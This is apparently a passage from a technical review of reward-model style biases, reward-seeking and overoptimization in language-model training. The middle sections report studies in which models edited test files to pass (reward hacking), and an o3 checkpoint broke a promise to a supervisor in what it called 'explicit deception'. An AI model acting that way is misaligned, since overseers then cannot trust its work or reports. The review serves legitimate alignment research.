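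Ravuru and Srivastava also searched the preference data in RewardBench 2. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of the associated label by 161. In the questions that test whether an answer stays on topic, length and formatting were common signs of the losing answer. They describe these patterns as known reward-model biases, but they tested no reward model on this data. An apologetic refusal may also be the right answer to a dangerous request, so a reward model that favours it could be responding to the intended signal.

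## Will a reward model prefer a worse answer in a better style?

Suppose lengthening an answer raises its reward by 0.3 points. If a factual error lowers the reward from the same model by 3 points, a padded wrong answer will rarely outscore a correct one, but if an error lowers it by only 0.1, the padded answer often will. Experiments that vary only style can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to vary correctness too to measure how much the model relies on each.

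*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. A reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. The correct description, which mentioned quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Padding the wrong version with "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct description.

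### Crossing correctness with style

RM-Bench is a set of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognizing the better author. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled answers until they had one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For general knowledge, they had GPT-4o insert errors into good answers, and people confirmed the errors. For safety, the wrong answer is either harmful or a needless refusal.

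GPT-4o's usual answers are long and use headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o then removes the formatting to make a plain version, and summarizes the plain version to make a short one. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is long and plain | Wrong answer is long and formatted |
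|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer is short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct answer is long and plain** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct answer is long and formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

Each of the easy, normal and hard scores is the average accuracy over the three cells with that label. A reward model that ignored style would get about the same score on all three. Favouring elaborate answers raises accuracy on the easy comparisons and lowers it on the hard ones, so a large gap between the easy and hard scores indicates reliance on style.

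The scores also allow a rough estimate of how much style is worth relative to correctness. Suppose the correct answer leads by $d$ points on average when the styles match, and a more elaborate style adds $s$ points. The average lead is then $d+s$ in easy comparisons, $d$ in normal ones and $d-s$ in hard ones. If leads vary between prompts along a logistic curve, which is close to a bell curve, the log-odds of each accuracy are proportional to the average lead, and

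$$\frac{s}{d} = \frac{\text{log-odds(easy)} - \text{log-odds(hard)}}{2 \times \text{log-odds(normal)}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a more elaborate style cancels the advantage of being correct.

### From 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best model averaged 70.1% accuracy overall but only 46.6% on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code, it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it preferred the wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time.

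The first four rows below are from those tests. The last two are newer models from Skywork, with scores that *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reproduces from the developers. The final column applies the formula above.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
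| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.7 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 1.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.2 |

The best reward models now handle hard comparisons well. Skywork's developers achieved this mainly through data, training most of the new series on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. The best version has only a small gap left.

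Recent papers often report only the average of the three scores, which can hide reliance on style. BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average (64.9% and 64.8%), although BTRM strongly favours elaborate answers and SOLAR slightly favours plain ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists averages for 21 reward models and judges, all but one between 64% and 75%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model and 84.2% for the same method with a much larger one. These averages don't show how the models would do on hard comparisons alone.

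The gap measures differences in content as well as style. In the general-knowledge section, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones 423. An answer a tenth as long leaves out content, and a reader might reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake.

A ratio can also be high because the model fails to detect errors. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that scored 52.2% on normal code comparisons, barely above chance. By the formula, style counted more than ten times as much as correctness in code, compared with about 1.5 times in general knowledge. Yet the gap between easy and hard comparisons was smaller in code (44 points) than in general knowledge (61 points). The ratio was high in code because correctness had little effect on the model's scores, not because style had an unusually large effect.

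### Reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues tried to shrink the gap by changing how much each training pair counts. They started with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 preference pairs. For each pair, they estimated a *susceptibility*, how much the model's loss on part of RM-Bench would change if that pair counted slightly more.

To estimate it, they made many small random changes to the trained model's parameters, staying near settings that fit the training data, and recorded the losses each time. If $\phi$ is the loss on hard comparisons, $\ell$ the loss on one training pair and $L$ the average training loss, the susceptibility is

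$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell - L)$$

When the altered models that do badly on a pair also tend to do badly on hard comparisons, $\chi$ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should reduce the hard loss. The researchers then calculated the smallest set of weight changes expected to raise the easy loss and lower the normal and hard losses, and trained a new model with the resulting weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

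| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| New weights, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| New weights, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the new model relied less on style, and the gap shrank from 45 points to 17. The normal score did not rise, so the model was no better at recognizing correct answers.

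The method also overcorrected on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. When the correct answer was the more elaborate one, accuracy on these questions fell from 96% to 52%, because the model now favoured short refusals too much. The researchers traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27. Restoring it to 1 reduced the fall from 44 points to 13 and kept the improvement on hard comparisons. Setting separate targets for five kinds of prompt, fifteen targets in all, almost eliminated the fall but hurt performance on RewardBench 2 more.

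A simpler scheme that weighted pairs only by their difference in length reversed the bias. Its easy score was 46% and its hard score 72%, though the researchers had not tuned it for the best result. The three-target version of the susceptibility-based weights also raised hard scores by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points on a larger one, but by only 2.8 points on a Llama model.

The researchers took their targets from RM-Bench and also used it as the main test, so the gains partly show that they could improve scores on the benchmark they were aiming at. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although they consulted it when choosing settings. The new weights lowered the RewardBench 2 score of every model they tried.

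### Finding the exchange rate

RM-Bench shows which answer a reward model scores higher, but not how much style it takes to outweigh an error. Researchers could measure this by adapting the point of subjective equality. They could take a correct answer and a copy with one known error, then pad the wrong copy in steps until the reward model scored both equally. The amount of padding added would measure how much style it takes to offset that error.

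The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose an error costs 1.2 points and every 100 words of padding add 0.3.

| Padding in the wrong answer | Lead of the correct answer | Probability that the correct answer is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 77% |
| 200 words | 0.6 | 65% |
| 400 words | 0 | 50% |
| 600 words | −0.6 | 35% |

The model is indifferent at 400 words, which therefore buy back the error:

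$$\frac{\text{points lost per error}}{\text{points gained per word}} = \frac{1.2}{0.003} = 400 \text{ words}$$

Another reward model might give the same 0.3 points for 100 words but deduct 4.8 for the error, so offsetting the error would take 1,600 words. Unlike a weight in reward points, this word count doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Adding the padding in steps matters because the effect of length may not be linear. If the reward stopped rising after 200 words, before the padding had offset the error, no amount of padding would offset it, and dividing one average effect by the other would give a wrong estimate of the padding needed. Padding the correct answer as well would show whether length has the same effect on right and wrong answers. The padding must add no information and leave everything else unchanged, which is difficult for the same reasons that rewriting is.

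Padding can also lower a score. The judge in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) slightly preferred shorter answers. The log-odds of it choosing an answer fell by 0.09 to 0.16 for each standard deviation increase in relative length.

There seem to be no published studies that gradually add a proxy to a worse answer until a reward model scores it the same as a better one. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) comes close in theory by splitting a model's preference into a core part and a spurious part. But it measures reliance with pairs of equally good responses that differ only in style, which show how much the model rewards style but not how much it penalizes errors.

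The experiment closest to this question is in *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers, and separately decide which answer in each pair had more of each of 87 qualities, such as correctness, empathy and detail. The researchers then used logistic regression to calculate how much weight each judge gave each quality. Each judge's weights were consistent across different halves of the data, but they differed between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

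We can't convert these weights into an equivalent number of words, because the judges only decided which answer had more of a quality, not how much more. A judge may also call an answer more correct because it already prefers that answer. Nobody varied the qualities independently, so the effects of correlated qualities are hard to separate, as they are in a regression on length and quality.

Economists have long estimated exchange rates from people's choices between options that differ in price and other attributes. The ratio of two fitted weights gives people's willingness to pay, for example in dollars per hour of travel saved. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models acting as travel assistants. Larger models gave meaningful values, but these differed systematically from human ones on particular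 attributes. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) calculated the same ratio under 64 combinations of formatting changes to the question. It also notes that the ratio may not be the point of indifference if a model favours one option regardless of its attributes. A reward model that scores each answer separately avoids favouring an answer because it comes first or second.

### What people give up for style

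The ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed allow a rough comparison with people. On a scale of 1 to 100, responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, and responses one standard deviation more relevant to the prompt were rated 3.69 points higher. With other features held fixed, a response one standard deviation less relevant would therefore need to be about 0.66 standard deviations longer to get the same rating. When people compared two responses from the same chatbot, both differences were about a third as large, but their ratio hardly changed.

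The same people had rated factual and helpful answers as highly important, at 89 and 90 out of 100. We can't tell whether they knowingly traded accuracy for length, because the study didn't measure correctness directly. Its stand-in for factual content, a count of numbers and capitalized words, barely correlated with how factual people thought a response was. The median response was also only 57 words long, so extra words may often have been useful.

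People also differed in how they valued length. The weight they gave it averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17, both relative to the spread of each person's ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, and an average exchange rate would misrepresent them.

Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between responses from two anonymous chatbots, estimates the value of style in another way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) investigated why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and found that controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking. This *style control* uses the same kind of formula as the debiasing method that Xu and colleagues examined, but with one strength for each chatbot instead of an unknown quality for each response. The same chatbot writes longer answers to some prompts than to others, so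 the votes can be used to separate its strength from the effect of style.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one chatbot has a strength advantage of 0.3 in log-odds over another, and that each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.2. The weaker chatbot would need answers 1.5 standard deviations longer to win half the votes. This calculation shows how much extra length makes up for a chatbot's lower general appeal, but not how much would make up for factual errors.

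The estimate would also be wrong if a chatbot's longer answers tended to be its better ones. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for emoji and emotional tone, which raises the same problem. It acknowledges that positive answers may also be better ones, and that its analysis is observational.

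## Does a trained model follow its developers or its grader?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an early conflict test in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The character starts at the left of each level, and the coin is normally at the far right. The researchers trained an agent until it completed these levels competently, then moved the coin to random places. The agent kept running to the end of the level, even when that meant missing the coin. The coin was the intended goal and running right was the proxy, but the ordinary levels could not separate them, just as ordinary photographs cannot separate shape from texture. A simulated mouse made the same mistake in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the mouse still went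 there when the cheese was somewhere else.

An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident, so its success rate overstates how much it relies on the coin. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with a simple program that moves and jumps to the right at random. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and that difference could just reflect its skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

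Langosco and colleagues solved the problem by breaking the link between the coin and the end of the level during training. The more often they placed the coin at random, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that small movements were enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

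### When the proxy is the grader

Language models may learn a proxy that designers can't easily separate from the intended signal. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning against a *grader*, an automated process that scores their outputs, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. They choose a grader that rewards what they want, so the outputs that score well are normally the ones they want. In that case, a model that aims for a high score will produce the same outputs as one that aims to do what its developers intend.

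In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to tell these two kinds of model apart. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking, because it might have learned a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all.

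By this definition, the cue is one of the model's beliefs instead of a feature of the input, so a researcher has to change that belief and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. The easiest way would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. In one published transcript, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice, so just counting its answers would have classified it as loyal to users.

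### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on invented documents that treat some claim as true. They wrote a description of a fictional world and had a language model extract its facts and expand them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what an authority prefers, but never showed an AI model acting on that preference, so that the trained model could not simply imitate the behaviour.

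Most of the claims were about harmless choices in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors or let them stop the program. Neither option is more correct than the other, so a change in the model's style should come from its beliefs about what others want.

The researchers first tried to instil one preference at a time. If a model writes more comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users want comprehensions, since developers presumably set up the grader to reward what users want. The researchers call this problem *belief transfer*. In these early trials, models trained to please a known authority changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority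 the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

To remove the ambiguity, they taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards comprehensions and the developers want loops, and taught a second copy the reverse. A model that follows its developers should write loops in the first case and comprehensions in the second, and a reward-seeker should do the opposite.

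Let $p_G$ be the share of programs with a feature, such as comprehensions, in the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and let $p_D$ be the share in the copy that learned that the developers prefer it. Højmark and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \log\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over its developers. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 75% counts the same as a rise from 95% to 98.3%. The researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count so a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't give an infinite gap.

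The gap can also be written in terms of cue weights. Suppose the log-odds of using a feature rise by $g$ if the grader prefers it and by $d$ if the developers do, and fall by the same amounts if they prefer the alternative. The gap is then

$$(g - d) - (d - g) = 2(g - d)$$

The gap shows the difference between the weights for the grader and the developers, but not either weight alone. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give a gap of 2, and so do weights of 3 and 2. A gap of zero could come from a model that ignores both the grader and the developers or from one that follows both equally. Training two more copies on documents in which the grader and the developers agree would give the sum of the weights, which is enough to calculate each one, but the experiments did not include such copies.

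### Does the gap find the right authority?

The researchers tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make the training examples, they instructed the model to act for one authority and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed the instruction and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own goal.

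On short Python tasks, every model favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, when the documents put the grader in conflict with users, the rate at which the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two conditions. The results mostly held in three other kinds of coding task, except that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader.

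Højmark and colleagues attribute this exception to the model rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate checks showed that the model trained to please users had learned its role least well. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The training did move the model towards users, so the method seems better at detecting changes in a model than at showing which authority it favours overall.

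They also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results, which makes success on their own models less impressive. A more independent test used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Redwood had rewarded any solution to a coding task that passed the tests, and both models learned *reward hacking*, which here meant editing the test files instead of solving the problem.

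| Model | Average gap towards the grader, original | Average gap towards the grader, after reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These are differences in the rate of comprehensions on the short tasks, averaged over conflicts between the grader and each of the other three authorities. The change in gpt-oss-120b looks smaller in percentage points than in log-odds. If the rates were centred on 50%, its log-odds gap would have nearly quadrupled, from about 1.4 to 5.2.

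The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have produced a broader sensitivity to graders. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi, which matches the larger change in gpt-oss-120b's gap. Kimi comes from a different company, so it has little reason to treat OpenAI's leadership as its developer. The rise in Kimi's gap is therefore more meaningful than the gap itself.

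Log-odds can be unstable when a feature is very rare. In one kind of task, Kimi almost never wrote code that catches errors. With 300 programs per condition, finding three such programs instead of none changes the log-odds by 1.4. Kimi's results on that task were therefore uncertain, and some of the gaps were negative.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. They used four checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three code features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict.

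Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gaps involving the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks, but the results were mixed on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma and on a set of practice exercises that models completed as agents.

To test a more serious conflict, the researchers wrote documents that set honesty against completing a task. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version reverses these preferences. In the test, a model must edit a file to finish a programming job. A supervisor will grant the necessary access only if the model promises never to use the editing tool, so the model must either break its promise or leave the job unfinished.

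| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are 1.90 and −2.31, so the gap is 4.2. Changing the belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint.

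The late checkpoint's written reasoning sometimes described the conflict openly. In one example, the checkpoint wrote that leadership treats any deception as a failure, then that the grader runs tests and would fail an unfinished job. It called its plan "explicit deception", made the promise and used the tool. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

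In a second test, a model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Both sets of documents can push behaviour in the same direction. At the early checkpoint, each set cut the rate of broken promises to well below its level before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. At the late checkpoint, the documents in which the grader rewards completion left the rate near its starting level, while those in which it rewards honesty lowered it sharply. The model already broke promises about that often before fine-tuning, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to. If the documents shift both conditions by the same amount in log-odds, the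 shift cancels in the gap, but not if the emphasis on honesty affects one condition more than the other.

The documents may also make one authority more prominent or believable than another. The researchers used the same amount of text for each authority and tried to keep the tone similar, but they can't rule out other differences. A fixed advantage for the grader would distort every absolute gap, but it would not by itself explain why the gap grew between two checkpoints trained on the same documents.

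A model also has to recall the documents during the task. Suppose a model always follows the grader's preference when it recalls the documents, and otherwise chooses each style half the time. With perfect recall, its rates would be 100% and 0%. If it recalled them in only 40% of runs, the rates would be 70% and 30%, and the gap would shrink from 100 points to 40. Recall was low in some environments, although the models could usually state the new facts when asked directly.

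Uneven recall could even bias the result toward the wrong authority. In another published transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that single quotes would satisfy the grader but did not mention that leadership wanted double quotes. It might have followed leadership if it had recalled both. But reinforcement learning may have taught it, among other things, to recall the grader first.

Later checkpoints might simply absorb documents better. The small gaps between the other authorities are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem, because a checkpoint that weighs users and leadership equally will show no gap between them however well it learns the documents, whereas an existing gap in favour of the grader would grow. The researchers examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning at later checkpoints, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the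 rise.

The published error bars cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of test runs. They leave out variation between fine-tuning runs, because each reported rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. The researchers repeated one experiment five times on a smaller model, with an earlier recipe, and obtained final rates between 82% and 86%. That range is 0.3 in log-odds and probably understates the true variation, because any two of the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents. Noise of that size could account for a good part of the early checkpoint's gap of 0.75, but not for a gap of 4.2.

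Other measures changed less during training. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%. In one test, the model is told to give an odd number, while attached data indicates that the grader rewards even ones. These measures record how often a model mentions or obeys a visible grader, whereas the gap records how much its behaviour changes when its beliefs do. Measuring explicit reasoning can also miss cases of grader awareness. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where it never mentioned a grader.

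The results come from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This may mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that poorly tuned documents could give the same null result on a new model.

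Even a large, reliable gap can have more than one explanation. A model might side with the grader while still trying to serve the company, because it treats the grader as better evidence of what the company really wants than its leadership's public statements. This explanation is less likely for the broken promises than for a choice of quotation marks, because the transcript contains an open admission of deception.

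### Why reinforcement learning might spread reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how traits spread during training with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in a population. The population here consists of a model's possible responses, and a trait can be anything measurable about them, such as their length or whether they mention a grader. In its simplest form, if training reproduced responses in proportion to their reward $r$, the average level of a trait $z$ would change by

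$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar{r}}$$

where the bars denote averages. Suppose 10% of responses involve reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the rest earn 0.5. The covariance is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.2$, or 0.018, and the average reward is 0.52. The share of responses with the trait rises by about 3.5 percentage points, to 13.5%.

A trait can spread during training without causing higher reward. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* rewarded only the quality of actions but gave them another trait correlated with quality. That trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Responses can therefore grow longer during training even if the grader gives length no weight. But a trait that never appears can't spread, because training has no examples of it to reinforce.

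*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards. At first, the habit is about 1,100 times as likely as the grader strategy, a lead of 7 in log-odds. Each of 1,000 training steps adds 0.01 to the log-odds weight of both the current environment's habit and the grader strategy.

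| Number of environments | Gain for each local habit | Gain for reward-seeking | Final lead of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | −2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | +2 |

With ten environments, reward-seeking ends up about seven times as likely as the local habit, because every training step strengthens reward-seeking but only a tenth of the steps strengthen any one habit. The example assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment transfers fully to the others, which may not be true of a real model.

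*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with its own mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

This differs from the coin experiment, in which more varied training made the agent rely less on the proxy. Moving the coin created levels where running right no longer earned the reward. Adding new kinds of task doesn't make reward-seeking fail in the same way, because each new task also has a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward still scores well.

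The o3 results are consistent with the hypothesis about variety but don't test it, because the checkpoints differ in how much training they had and the researchers did not vary the mix of tasks. To test it directly, researchers could train some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, using the same amount of computation for each, then compare their log-odds gaps.

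## Do measured weights predict what optimization will change?

A cue weight describes how a reward model's score changes when someone edits a response. Training a policy against that reward model makes high-scoring responses more common rather than editing individual ones, so the resulting changes depend on both the reward model's weights and how the policy's own responses vary.

### From scores to behaviour

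As before, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, describe this as an exponential tilt of the starting policy. Let $f$ be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length. For a single prompt, the average of $f$ under the best policy is

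$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[f\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where the averages on the right run over the starting policy's responses. If $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Substituting this and dropping the terms in $1/\beta^2$ and beyond gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f] \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f, r)}{\beta}$$

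Training makes a feature more common if responses with more of it tend to score higher, whatever the reason. The covariance between the feature and the score has to be computed within each prompt and then averaged, because training shifts probability between responses to the same prompt. If hard questions get long answers and low scores, that pattern across prompts does not train the policy to write shorter answers.

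The approximation works only for small changes. Suppose half of a policy's responses contain a list, and a list adds one point to the reward. The covariance between lists and reward is then 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts that the share of responses with lists will rise to 75%, and the exact answer is 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it predicts an impossible 300%, while the exact answer is just under 100%.

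### One scorer, two policies

The two-cue scorer, $q + 0.5p$, shows why the weights are not enough. The covariances are

$$\operatorname{Cov}(p, r) = \operatorname{Cov}(p,q) + 0.5\operatorname{Var}(p) \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(q, r) = \operatorname{Var}(q) + 0.5\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)$$

Suppose one policy's responses vary equally in quality and length, as before, and another's vary twice as much in length. The correlation between quality and length is 0.6 in both.

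| | Length varies as much as quality | Length varies twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the proxy | $(0.6 + 0.5)/\beta = 1.1/\beta$ | $(1.2 + 2)/\beta = 3.2/\beta$ |
| Change in quality | $(1 + 0.3)/\beta = 1.3/\beta$ | $(1 + 0.6)/\beta = 1.6/\beta$ |

The scorer's weights are 1 and 0.5 in both columns, yet the proxy moves nearly three times as far in the second. These results are exact for any $\beta$ when, as here, the cues are normally distributed and the score is a weighted sum.

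The 1.1 in the first column is also the slope from regressing the score on length alone. That slope overstated the scorer's weight on length, but multiplying it by the variance of length gives the right forecast of how much length will change, because training, like the regression, doesn't separate length from the quality that accompanies it. The naive estimate that Reber and colleagues rightly reject as a measure of what length adds to a score can therefore be a better guide to how long the responses will become. Researchers would have to compute it within prompts, on the policy's own responses.

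A reward model's *audit distribution* is the set of responses researchers test it on. Even a reward model that is very accurate there can produce a bad policy, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ magnifies errors that raise the score. Higuchi and colleagues make this point when they argue for judging a reward model by the policy it produces. Suppose all responses should get the same score, and a reward model scores them correctly except for one in a thousand, which it overrates by 3 points. Its average error is only 0.003 points. With $\beta = 0.5$, the overrated responses become about 400 times as likely relative to the others, and their share grows from 0.1% to 29%.

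### What makes quality fall?

Quality rises for both policies in the table, and more for the one that varies length more. So relying on a proxy doesn't by itself make optimization harmful.

Optimizing against the same reward model can improve one policy and harm another if the proxy lowers true value. Suppose each unit of length wastes enough of readers' time to offset 0.8 units of quality, so that the true value of a response is $q - 0.8p$. True value then changes by $(1.3 - 0.88)/\beta$ for the first policy, a gain of $0.42/\beta$, and by $(1.6 - 2.56)/\beta$ for the second, a loss of $0.96/\beta$.

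The penalty for length may also grow as responses get longer. Suppose the true value is $q - 0.1p^2$, which penalizes large departures from the usual length much more than small ones. The changes for the first policy are then as follows.

| $\beta$ | Reward-model score | Quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| 0.2 | +9.3 | +6.5 | +3.5 |
| 0.1 | +18.5 | +13.0 | +0.9 |
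| 0.05 | +37.0 | +26.0 | −22.4 |

True value rises until $\beta$ reaches about 0.19, then falls while the score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimization* as the regime in which more proxy reward means less true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimized against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

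The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. In the squared-cost example, $d$ is proportional to $1/\beta$, so true value follows the best-of-n curve exactly. Gao and colleagues chose that curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then checked its predictions up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward held up better under optimization. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the start. Changing the KL penalty had no measurable effect on the gold reward at a given distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping early, although they warn that this result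 may depend on the training settings.

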